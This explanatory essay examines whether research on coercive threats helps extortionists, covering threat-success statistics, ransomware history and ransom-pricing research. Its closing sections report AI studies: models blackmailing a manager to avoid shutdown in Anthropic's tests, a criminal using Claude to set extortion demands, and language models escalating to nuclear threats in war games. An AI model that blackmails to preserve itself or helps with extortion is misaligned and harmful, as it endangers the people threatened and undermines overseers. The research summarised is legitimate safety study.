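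Private citizens can also respond to pressure in ways their government does not control. According to *Elbows Up*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, land crossings into American border communities in March and April 2026 were still about 20 percent below their 2024 level, after a period of American economic pressure on Canada. In an April survey, 57 percent of Canadians said that American trade policies had made them less likely to visit the United States in the following year. Some may also have had other reasons not to travel, but a model of two governments bargaining over tariffs would not have included their travel decisions.

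Advisers may also forget that states, like ransomware gangs, need targets to believe they will be spared if they comply. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so. Suppose a powerful state is 90 percent likely to carry out its threat if the target refuses, and the target thinks it is 50 percent likely to do so even if the target complies. With the payoffs of the threat game, the target loses 9 on average by refusing and 10 by complying, so it should refuse. A weaker state might be only 70 percent likely to punish a refusal, but also only 10 percent likely to attack a target that had complied. The target would then lose 7 on average by refusing and 6 by complying, so a perfectly rational target would give in to the weaker state but not to the stronger one.

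### How often do threats between states succeed?

The record of real threats also suggests that power is less useful than it looks. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one or more states threatened military force unless another state changed something. The target complied fully in 87 cases, or 41.4 percent. This is slightly higher than the 35 percent that Downes arrived at from five studies, some of which may have defined success differently.

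| Compellent threats, 1918–2001 | Cases | Full compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Threatener spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatener spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the threatener had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| Threatener had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatener also made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Threatener made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

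An adviser who expected targets to give in to superior force would usually have been wrong. But these are simple comparisons, and Sechser warns that they can't replace an analysis that accounts for other factors. States choose whom to threaten and what to demand, so powerful states may ask for more, while weak states may make threats only when they are confident of success. The last two rows are consistent with rational targets looking for evidence that a threat is serious, but states may also mobilise mainly in the disputes they care about most.

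The overall success rate depends on what counts as a threat. Sechser includes only explicit demands, so his data leave out targets that gave in to a hint. He also includes threats that may have been insincere, such as a demand that a leader expects the target to reject and wants to use as an excuse for war. Both choices probably lower the success rate.

If a threatener with the payoffs of the threat game succeeded 41.4 percent of the time and carried out every threat that failed, he would gain about 0.9 per threat on average. If carrying out a threat reduced his payoff by 4 instead of 2, he would lose about 0.3 per threat. States that threaten war can lose a great deal by fighting one, so an overoptimistic prediction can harm the threatener as well as the target.

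A threatener who meets resistance can also give up. On 17 January 2026 the United States announced tariffs on eight European countries that had said they would position troops in Greenland. The tariffs would start at 10 percent in February and rise to 25 percent by June unless the countries formally backed an American purchase of the island. CSIS's *Why Economic Coercion Over Greenland Would Backfire* reports that Washington dropped the threat four days later.

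### Does studying economics make people less cooperative?

In 1993 the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that about 60 percent of economics majors defected in a prisoner's dilemma played for money, compared with 39 percent of other students. If economics courses caused the difference, teaching people about rational conflict could make conflict more common, even if nobody used the theory to give advice.

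But selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. John Carter and Michael Irons found in 1991 that economics students kept more for themselves in the Ultimatum Game than other students did, and that this difference already existed when they started the subject. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier later studied students at the University of Zurich, who decided every semester whether to give money to two funds for other students. Those in economics and business gave less from the beginning, and the gap did not grow as they studied.

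Frank and his colleagues had tried to address this by asking students at the beginning and end of a semester what they would do if they found a lost envelope containing $100, or if a supplier forgot to bill them for a computer. Over the semester, students in a microeconomics course that emphasised self-interest and game theory were more likely than astronomy students to become less honest in what they said they would do. However, the students had chosen their own courses, and their answers were hypothetical. When Anthony Yezer and colleagues left envelopes containing $10 in classrooms, economics students returned 56 percent of them and other students returned 31 percent.

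More recently, Daniele Girardi and colleagues compared changes in students taking intermediate microeconomics with changes in students taking another subject over the same period. They found no clear effect on how selfishly the students behaved or how selfish they expected others to be. This is a better test than comparing final-year students because it accounts for initial differences between the groups.

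John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee randomly assigned some people in a laboratory to a brief lesson on self-interest and strategic reasoning. Those who received it then behaved more selfishly than the others in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the Ultimatum Game, the lesson reduced pairs' combined earnings rather than just shifting money from one player to the other.

These results may be compatible. People who have just had a lesson on self-interest may take it as a hint about how to play the next game, and the effect may wear off before the end of a semester. Still, the lesson resembles a briefing that an official hears just before a negotiation. Economics courses probably do little to make people less cooperative in general, but reminding negotiators to expect self-interest right before they bargain could make them tougher than is good for either side.

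### Why use idealised models at all?

A model of rational agents can be useful even if people don't behave as it predicts, because researchers can compare their actual behavior with the prediction. Powers and Altman could attribute defiance to reactance only because they had worked out which differences between a threat and a natural cost would matter to a rational target. Without that benchmark, they could have observed that people often refuse threats, but an ordinary calculation of costs might have explained the refusals.

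Models also help expose inconsistent reasoning. An official might argue that a rival will surely give in because war would be disastrous for it, and also that his own country must never give in because its reputation is at stake. Writing down both sides' payoffs would force him to explain why the rival doesn't care about its own reputation too.

Intuition is not a reliable alternative, partly because people's intuitions about threats conflict. *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two classic views. One holds that crises get worse because threats are not credible enough, so leaders should be firm. The other holds that they get worse because each side retaliates against the other's provocations, so leaders should compromise. The paper examines what states did in 475 crises and whether each kind of action tended to shorten or lengthen them, and it finds support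 for neither view in its classic form. A shorter crisis isn't always better, but the result is a reason not to replace a rational model with a simple rule that threats backfire.

In a 1989 debate in the journal *World Politics*, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended rational deterrence theory, which holds that a state will not attack if it expects to lose more than it gains. They said the theory requires leaders only to act as if they had made this calculation. They also objected that its critics relied on case studies of crises, where deterrence had often already failed. Suppose 100 leaders consider attacking a neighbour. Ninety quietly decide against it, and the other ten start crises, seven of which end in an attack. A historian who studies only the crises will find that deterrence failed 70 percent of the time, although it failed in 7 percent of all cases.

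Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that leaders under strong political pressure often misjudge the risks and attack even when the other side's threat is credible. They also disputed how Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, who had tested the theory statistically, classified their cases. In Sechser's example, Washington saw its threats against China over Taiwan in the 1950s as deterrent, meant to protect Taiwan, but Beijing could see them as compellent, meant to make it accept the division of its country. If researchers cannot agree on what a threat was meant to do, they will also disagree about whether it worked.

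Achen and Snidal's objection is a good reason not to use famous crises to estimate how often deterrence fails. It is less reassuring to an adviser in the middle of a crisis, who is already dealing with one of the ten leaders whom the threat of war did not deter before a crisis began. A theory that is right about most leaders could still be wrong about this one.

### A better model can also help a threatener

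Research on anger and fairness could reduce the danger of naive advice, but threateners can use it too. Suppose again that 75 percent of targets refuse. A threatener who learns only this figure will make no threats. If he also learns why people refuse, he may find a way to lower the figure. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang suggest that provocation could explain why states often make coercive demands privately at first and rarely spell out their public ones. If a private demand and a face-saving excuse reduced refusals to 40 percent, the threatener would gain 2.2 per threat. Targets would lose 7 on average, whereas they would have lost nothing had he known only the original refusal rate.

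He might instead learn to recognise the people who give in. Out of 100 targets, he would then threaten only 25, gain 125 in total and never have to carry out a threat. The targets would still lose 125 between them to extortion, though this is much less than the 875 they would lose if he naively threatened them all.

A target's anger can make it more willing to fight, but it can also help the threatener by making the threat more believable. *Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) adds provocation to a rational model of bargaining and finds that it can make signals of resolve more credible. Bluffing states have more to fear than resolved ones from enraging an opponent, so a state that takes that risk is more likely to mean what it says.

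Targets and peacemakers can use the same findings. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang list several incidents in which a costly public apology reduced tension, including the 1999 NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They suggest that an apology repairs some of the damage to the other country's honour, so that country has less need to retaliate.

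## Have criminals used research on extortion?

Ransomware is a good test of whether criminals learn from published research on threats, because we can compare the research with what criminals did. This software locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Researchers described an effective form of it in 1996, long before it became a common crime, and economists have since published papers on how criminals could earn more from it.

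In the first known case, in 1989, an evolutionary biologist named Joseph Popp mailed people floppy disks that claimed to hold information about AIDS. A program on the disks eventually scrambled the names of the victim's files and demanded $189, to be mailed to an address in Panama. The scheme failed technically because the key that would undo the damage was inside the program, where experts could find it.

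Adam Young and Moti Yung, a former hacker and a cryptographer, were at Columbia University in about 1995 when they wondered how devastating such an attack could become, according to *Cryptovirology*, their 2017 retrospective in Communications of the ACM. At a conference in 1996, they presented a version that used two keys. The program contains a key that can only lock files, and the attacker keeps the key that unlocks them, so experts who take the program apart find nothing that helps the victim. Young and Yung suggested that an attacker could demand electronic money, and they advised people to keep backups.

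Few criminals used the method over the next 15 years. Gpcode, which appeared in 2005, implemented it correctly only after several failed attempts. CryptoLocker, discovered in 2013, was among the first programs to do so from the start, and many imitators followed.

### Did the 1996 paper enable the crime?

An ordinary extortionist has to take a loss or a risk to carry out his threat when a target refuses. With ransomware, the harm has already happened, and the attacker carries out his threat by keeping the key. In the threat game, this reduces his loss from carrying out the threat from 2 to 0. If 81 percent of targets refuse, a threatener who loses 2 at each refusal averages a loss of 0.67 per threat, but one who loses nothing at a refusal averages a gain of 0.95. A ransomware attacker can therefore continue at refusal rates that would stop other extortionists, as long as he spends little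 on the attacks themselves. Young and Yung had found a new way to make a threat credible, which is the kind of discovery Clifton worried about.

Criminals may not have got the method from research. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017) write in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* that malware developers apparently stumbled on it and refined it mostly by trial and error. Gpcode's clumsy development supports this, as do the many later programs that repeated Popp's mistake. Errors in TorLocker, active in 2014, let experts recover the files in more than 70 percent of cases. But Hernandez-Castro and colleagues also point out that a criminal who knew the academic work could still easily get such a complicated program wrong, so the mistakes don't prove that nobody had read it. Two-key encryption had also been public since the 1970s, and a criminal who understood it might have had the same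 idea unaided.

Young and Yung say they described the exact business model that ransomware gangs now use. This shows that they predicted the crime well, but the gangs could have developed the same model without ever hearing of their work.

Criminals also needed a way to reach victims and a way to get paid. In 1996, most home computers were online only while their owners were dialled in. CryptoLocker later spread partly through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a criminal's control. Gpcode's author asked for payment in e-gold, an early online currency, but Bitcoin, which began in 2009, made it much easier to collect ransoms from strangers without being caught. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020), in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, consider cryptocurrencies arguably as important to the rise of ransomware as the technical knowledge.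 August, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency on Cybersecurity*, write that cryptocurrencies prompted a shift from older kinds of attack to ransomware. Some gangs have accepted prepaid vouchers, so Bitcoin may not have been strictly necessary. But CryptoLocker appeared 17 years after the 1996 paper and only four years after Bitcoin, which suggests that difficulty collecting money had held criminals back more than a lack of ideas.

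The warning did little for defenders either. Young and Yung recall people saying that the attack achieved no more than deleting a hard drive would, or that no victim would ever pay. A reviewer of their 2004 book found it of "little practical use" to people who seriously studied malicious software. The public mostly ignored the warning, and ransomware would probably have arrived at about the same time without it.

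### Papers on how much to charge

Economists began to study ransom demands once ransomware was common. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova treat the criminal as a monopolist who sells the victim a key. They surveyed 149 people at the University of Kent about what their files were worth to them. Assuming that every victim gets the same demand, they estimated that criminals would earn the most by asking for about £950, which would bring in £99 per victim even though only around 10 percent would pay. More than 40 percent would pay £150, but that demand would bring in only about £60 per victim. They expected criminals to raise their demands, tailor them to each victim and stop bargaining.

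*To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts to ransomware a model of kidnapping that the game theorist Reinhard Selten published in the 1970s. A criminal who cares only about money would rather accept a small offer than get nothing, so a victim who knows this can offer very little. In the model, the criminal's bargaining power comes from the victim's fear that a low offer will provoke the criminal into destroying the files. Selten called this reaction "irrational aggression", and without it the criminal cannot credibly demand anything. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that a criminal does best to be tough on victims who don't pay and to return the files of those who do.

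This is close to business advice for extortionists. Cartwright and colleagues justified publishing it by arguing that criminals will probably move towards the best strategy anyway, "by accident or not", because they make more money the closer they get to it. Working out the strategy in advance gives the police a chance to stay ahead. By 2020, according to Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, law enforcement was already using their pricing model to judge which new kinds of ransomware were most dangerous.

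The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how soon criminals would have made the same discoveries. If it would have taken them ten years, a paper that cut this to two would have done a lot of harm. The 2017 paper suggested that more skilful criminals might leave society better off, because more victims would get their files back. But the 2020 paper estimated that better strategies would raise the average loss from about £150 to about £250 per victim and roughly double the criminals' profits. Tailored demands would let victims recover some extra files, but the criminals' larger profits would probably outweigh that benefit.

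The economists' predictions can help to show whether criminals were following their work.

| What the economists expected | What criminals did |
| --- | --- |
| Higher demands | The average demand had already risen from $294 to $679 by mid-2016, before the first paper |
| Demands tailored to the victim | At least two programs did this crudely in 2016. GandCrab did it more systematically by 2018 |
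| No bargaining | In 2019 almost all genuine ransomware still let victims make a counter-offer |
| Files reliably returned after payment | About two thirds of CryptoLocker victims who paid got their files back. In 2026 some gangs still broke their promises |

Criminals had begun to do the first two things before the economists wrote about them, and charging rich customers more is an obvious idea. The advice not to bargain is less obvious, so if gangs had followed it, that would be better evidence that they used the research, but most did not. According to the 2017 paper, a security company asked the operators of four kinds of ransomware for a discount, and only one refused. Even the gang behind Jigsaw, which deleted more of the victim's files every hour, cut its price by 17 percent.

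Criminals may have had good reasons to ignore this advice. The pricing model assumes that they know little about each victim and, according to the paper that describes it, is less suited to attacks on particular organisations. A gang that isn't sure how much a company can afford may learn something by haggling. A gang will also find it hard to build a reputation for keeping promises if the police may shut it down within months or if it has dozens of rivals. These results suggest that gangs work out their own methods, although a few could have read the papers and rejected the parts that didn't suit them.

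### Where extortionists learn

Leaks from the gangs give more direct evidence. In February 2022 someone released tens of thousands of internal messages from Conti, then one of the largest ransomware groups, after it declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The messages showed that Conti had managers, salaries and training for recruits, and that members looked up victims' revenue in the kind of commercial databases salespeople use. The group's training material, which an unhappy associate leaked in 2021, consisted mostly of technical instructions. Press accounts of these leaks describe people learning from colleagues and manuals. They don't mention economics papers, though journalists had little reason to look for them.

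Studies of negotiations suggest the same conclusion. Researchers at the security company Fox-IT examined more than 700 negotiations in 2021 and found that, before talks began, the gangs often had a good idea of what a victim would pay, which they had learned from earlier victims and the victim's own financial records. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a quarterly report from a company that helps victims of extortion, warns senior lawyers that gangs study the profiles on their firms' websites to deceive them by email and phone.

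Gangs also copy whatever has recently worked. Some have reused the ransom notes of better-known rivals to benefit from their reputations, and others sell ready-made ransomware to people who could not write it. Young and Yung describe a spiral in which attacks led to news coverage, which drew in more criminals. More people probably learned to attempt extortion from news that hospitals and police departments were paying ransoms than from any academic paper.

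Publicity can also help a gang by teaching victims that paying works. Cartwright and colleagues give the example of an FBI agent who said publicly in 2015 that the bureau often advised people just to pay. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks in 2017 had the opposite effect, because they spread the idea that paying was pointless.

A gang that learns from its own success may also keep using a method after it becomes less effective. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes five campaigns that a group called CL0P ran with the same plan. Each time, CL0P bought a method of breaking into widely used business software, stole data from many organisations at once and threatened to publish it. Coveware estimates that nearly 25 percent of victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, which probably earned tens of millions of dollars. Few paid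 in the fifth, in late 2025. LeMagIT's *Rançongiciel*, drawing on Coveware's analysis, explains that organisations have realised that paying does not free them from the legal duty to report a breach and does little to protect them from lawsuits.

### Criminals with AI tools

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. The criminal used Claude to go through stolen financial records, suggest how much to demand and write threats suited to each victim. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The same report describes another criminal who used Claude to create ransomware for sale and who apparently lacked the skill to write it unaided.

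Police have seen simpler uses of technology. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were altering photographs from social media to convince families that they had kidnapped a relative. Image tools make these photographs easy to forge, and the forgeries let an extortionist threaten someone he has not kidnapped. A Coveware specialist told the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp that criminals' use of AI was helping threats to evolve (*「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想*, 2026).

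The Anthropic case suggests that tools may matter more than theory to most extortionists. In 2020 Hernandez-Castro and colleagues thought setting an individual price for each victim was still a long way off. Five years later a criminal could ask an AI system to suggest a price without having read any economics. The obscurity of academic papers therefore offers less protection, since a threatener may be able to use a finding without knowing it exists.

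It is hard to tell how much AI has changed extortion overall. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and the number of organisations attacked does not show how many paid. The share of victims who pay has kept falling while AI tools have improved. Criminals may be using AI mainly to attack more people, which would not make any single threat more persuasive.

### What defenders gained

Theorists of ransomware also studied how to resist it. *On the economics of ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models how organisations decide whether to invest in backups, and whether backups across an industry could deter attacks. An organisation with a good backup has little reason to pay, which protects it and makes ransomware less profitable for criminals who might attack others. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that governments might subsidise backups for this reason. They also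 find that attacks are so cheap that security measures alone will deter criminals only if they are nearly perfect.

The research has also examined insurance, which can affect whether a company pays a ransom, just as it can affect whether a kidnapped person's family pays. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* uses a game-theoretic framework and interviews with 65 professionals to identify ways insurance can make a victim more or less likely to pay.

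Ransomware victims now pay much less often than they used to. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* and ASCII.jp give figures for Coveware's clients, and Trent's *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (2026) gives a figure from the security company GuidePoint.

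| Period | Measured by | Share of victims who paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Chainalysis | 78.9% |
| 2024 | Chainalysis | 62.8% |
| 2025 | Chainalysis | 28% |
| July–September 2025 | Coveware | 23% |
| April–June 2026 | Coveware | 19% |
| July–September 2026 | GuidePoint | Under 21% |

The companies see different victims, so only figures from the same company show a trend. A low payment rate is not necessarily bad for criminals, as the estimate of £950 showed. *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026), from Coveware's owner Veeam, reports that the average payment rose by 176 percent to $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the payment rate fell to a record low. But a few very large payments caused much of that increase, and the median payment halved to $150,000.

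Total income is a better guide to whether victims are paying less because criminals are demanding more or because defences have improved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransoms in 2025. Since payments fell 8 percent while attacks rose 50 percent, income per attack fell by about 39 percent, or by about a third if late discoveries raise the total to $900 million. If gangs had moved to a more profitable price, income per attack should have risen. Chainalysis credits better responses to attacks, closer attention from regulators and police action. Economic research may have contributed to some of these, but the value of backups was clear without game theory.

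Fewer ransomware victims are paying, but the number of attacks has not yet fallen. If 100 attacks in 2024 became 150 in 2025, Chainalysis's rates imply that the number of victims who paid fell from about 63 to 42, while the number who refused rose from 37 to 108. These figures are rough, partly because TechRadar also reports that the number of payments stayed about the same. The pattern resembles the stage in the threat game at which more targets refuse but threats are still worth making. That stage could last a long time, because a ransomware gang loses almost nothing when a victim refuses.

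Criminals have responded to backups by stealing data as well as locking it, and the Coveware specialist told ASCII.jp that theft occurred in 97 percent of recent cases. But a promise to delete stolen data is less credible than a promise to unlock files, because the victim can't check that no copy remains. One victim paid eight times. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a June 2026 attack on customer records held by the company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second gang turned out to have kept samples. Only 15 percent of Coveware's clients now pay when criminals steal data without locking it.

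## Can published work on threats change how AI systems behave?

Extortionists seem to have paid little attention to academic papers on threats, but these papers can influence AI systems, even if they were written with only human readers in mind. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, which include scholarship on strategy. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in this text. Later training teaches it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

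Published work on threats could teach a model a tactic, make it more inclined to use that tactic, or lead it to recommend the tactic to a user. Each effect can occur without the others. For instance, Claude advised a criminal who asked how much ransom to demand, but it made no threat on its own behalf. Knowledge of a tactic alone is poor evidence that a model is dangerous, because a model has to know what blackmail is to refuse to help with it.

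### The blackmail tests

The best-known evidence about AI models' inclination to make threats comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers. Each model worked for an invented company, had a harmless business goal and could send emails without approval. In one scenario, it learned from the company's emails that a manager was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In a text-only version of this test, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in 96 percent of runs. The rate was almost as high for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta.

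The set-up is contrived. An inbox that reveals both an affair and a planned shutdown resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model that uses the affair to prevent the shutdown may simply be continuing the story. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* report gives some evidence that Claude wasn't only playing along with an obvious test. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. But a model's statements may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The rates also come from scenarios designed to tempt the models, so they don't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary work. When Anthropic published the report in June 2025, it had seen no such case in real use.

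Schelling's advice on credibility would add little to a threat from a model in this position. If the company is going to wipe the model anyway, the model loses little by exposing the affair, so the manager already has good reason to believe the threat.

### Did stories about evil AI cause the blackmail?

In May 2026 Anthropic said the original cause was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*.

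*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations without tools such as email, so it gave the models little guidance on how to act when working alone. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave, most likely from science fiction. This fits the result of a related test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

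They also tried several remedies. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, reduced the model's own misbehavior at least as much.

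Training on these conversations made the model less inclined to blackmail the manager but did not remove its knowledge of how to do it. In one published example, the model listed blackmail as its first option, noted that the evidence could destroy his marriage, and rejected the idea as a betrayal of basic ethical principles.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This is good evidence that text can change how likely a model is to make threats. It is weaker evidence that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail in the first place, because Anthropic did not retrain the model without those stories.

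Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer misbehaves at all in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that it could still misbehave in situations they have not tried. Later models may have learned about the tests from the report and its press coverage, which would make a good score harder to interpret.

### Experiments that change the training text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the cause. It compared four models whose training data differed in its content about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), making it far smaller than the leading models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

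The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most of the text about AI, which meant replacing about 9 percent of the data. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus millions of AI-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The documents for one model described AI systems misbehaving, and those for the other described AI systems behaving well when a lot was at stake.

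All four models then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers wrote documents to match only some of the questions, so they could test whether any effect extended to the rest.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
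| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Each question had only two answers, so a model that guessed would have chosen the misaligned one half the time. The increase from 45 to 51 percent with bad examples is therefore weak evidence that the model had become more inclined to misbehave, especially as it did no worse on questions that no document covered. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for the fall to 9 percent with good examples. The model had not just memorised those answers either, because it did equally well on the questions that no document covered.

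Later training removed the harm but kept much of the benefit. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training on conversations and on comparisons between better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model's training data contained many examples of it. However, some of the harm persisted when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining.

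Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each version, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. They also found that fiction did little good, whereas Anthropic found that it helped, perhaps because the stories were different. Some of their stories were old novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, with a friendly AI added. Anthropic's stories narrated how an AI made its decisions and why.

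### Research on threats is a different kind of text

Anthropic and Tice et al. both tested the effects of text about how AI systems behave, not research on threats. A model could learn from such text how an AI is expected to act. Most research on threats is about governments, kidnappers or unnamed players in a game, and a model could learn tactics from it without concluding that an AI should use them.

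Writing about conflict between AI systems is closer to what the experiments tested. Kokotajlo's post on commitment races describes two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullies and end up at war, and many websites describe Roko's imagined AI that tortures people. A model might learn from such passages that systems like it behave this way. The passages could also do some good, because many of the helpful documents in the pretraining experiment described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. Nobody has measured either effect.

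The amount of text matters too. The pretraining experiment added more than 5 billion tokens about AI misbehaving. At about 10,000 tokens per research paper, that is more than 500,000 papers, surely far more than exist on threats. But Anthropic found a clear improvement after adding only 14 million tokens of stories, or about 1,400 papers' worth, late in training. A small literature could have more influence if a developer gave it extra weight at that stage, for instance because academic papers are usually well written.

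### Nuclear crises played by language models

Simulated crises are closer to the situations that Schelling wrote about. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models run invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date.

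Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, totaling 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and at least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 percent of games. The opponent reduced its own level of force after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear threats or strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some concession.

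The games' rules may explain part of this. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that restraint led to losing. A real leader who won by using nuclear weapons would also have to live with the consequences. The games are better evidence of what models will do when the rules reward escalation than of what they would do in a real crisis.

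Even so, the models played differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and lost every one of them against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75 percent. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's later training had taught it to avoid escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this. If so, a model that looks safe in one test may make threats when it is about to lose.

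### Did the models learn this from Schelling?

Payne found that the models often reasoned in ways Schelling would have recognised. They discussed commitment explicitly in 62 to 85 percent of games, depending on the model. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements while the stakes were low, but later it often did more than it had announced. Gemini treated being unpredictable as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns and referred to the "rationality of irrationality", a phrase Payne associates with Schelling.

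But Payne's instructions had already described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and said that his behaviour kept adversaries guessing. Gemini sometimes repeated this wording when it explained its strategy. Payne responds to the charge of priming by pointing out that every model played both leaders and that the models' styles differed greatly. GPT-5.2, for instance, never used unpredictability as a strategy. This shows that the instructions did not dictate the models' behaviour, but Gemini still might not have acted mad without them.

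Payne thinks the models' strategic skills probably come from both human language in general and the strategic literature in their training data. He also suggests that their readiness to use small nuclear weapons may reflect Cold War writing that treated such weapons as usable. These are reasonable guesses, but he could not test them by varying the training data.

The models could also have learned all this elsewhere. Novels often feature blackmail, history books describe many ultimatums, and newspapers regularly discuss whether a government's threats are credible. Schelling's ideas have long been part of journalism and accounts of the Vietnam War, so a developer who removed every academic paper on threats from the training data would leave most of those ideas in it. Ordinary text probably accounts for most of what the tests have found, since a model doesn't need theory to blackmail a manager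 over an affair or threaten to escalate a war.

Research could add more to what models know about topics that ordinary text rarely covers, such as how two programs can read each other's source code and make binding commitments. A model could use such a method only if it had read about it or could work it out, and had the technical means. The crisis simulations did not test this, because the models could only make announcements and build a reputation. As models become better at reasoning, they may need less help from papers to discover such methods.

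### Advice about threats

A model that never threatens anyone could still advise a government to make threats. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real states in invented situations. In 76 of these, the state faced a crisis or conflict, and the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM, and most of these recommended a threat. There was no correct answer, and a threat might sometimes be a sensible way to deter an attack, so the rates do not measure how much of the advice was bad.

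Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. They may have learned this from news coverage, or they may have inferred that a weak country has fewer alternatives. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. This may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is different, which would be another sign that models learn attitudes as well as facts from their training text.

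The advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to what a model tends to recommend, and an official who asks only once may get advice that the model would not repeat.

The wording of instructions can also affect how AI systems behave. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and other parties in 3,604 games about Greenland's future. All eight became more aggressive when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. Instructions that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future returned aggression almost to its usual level.

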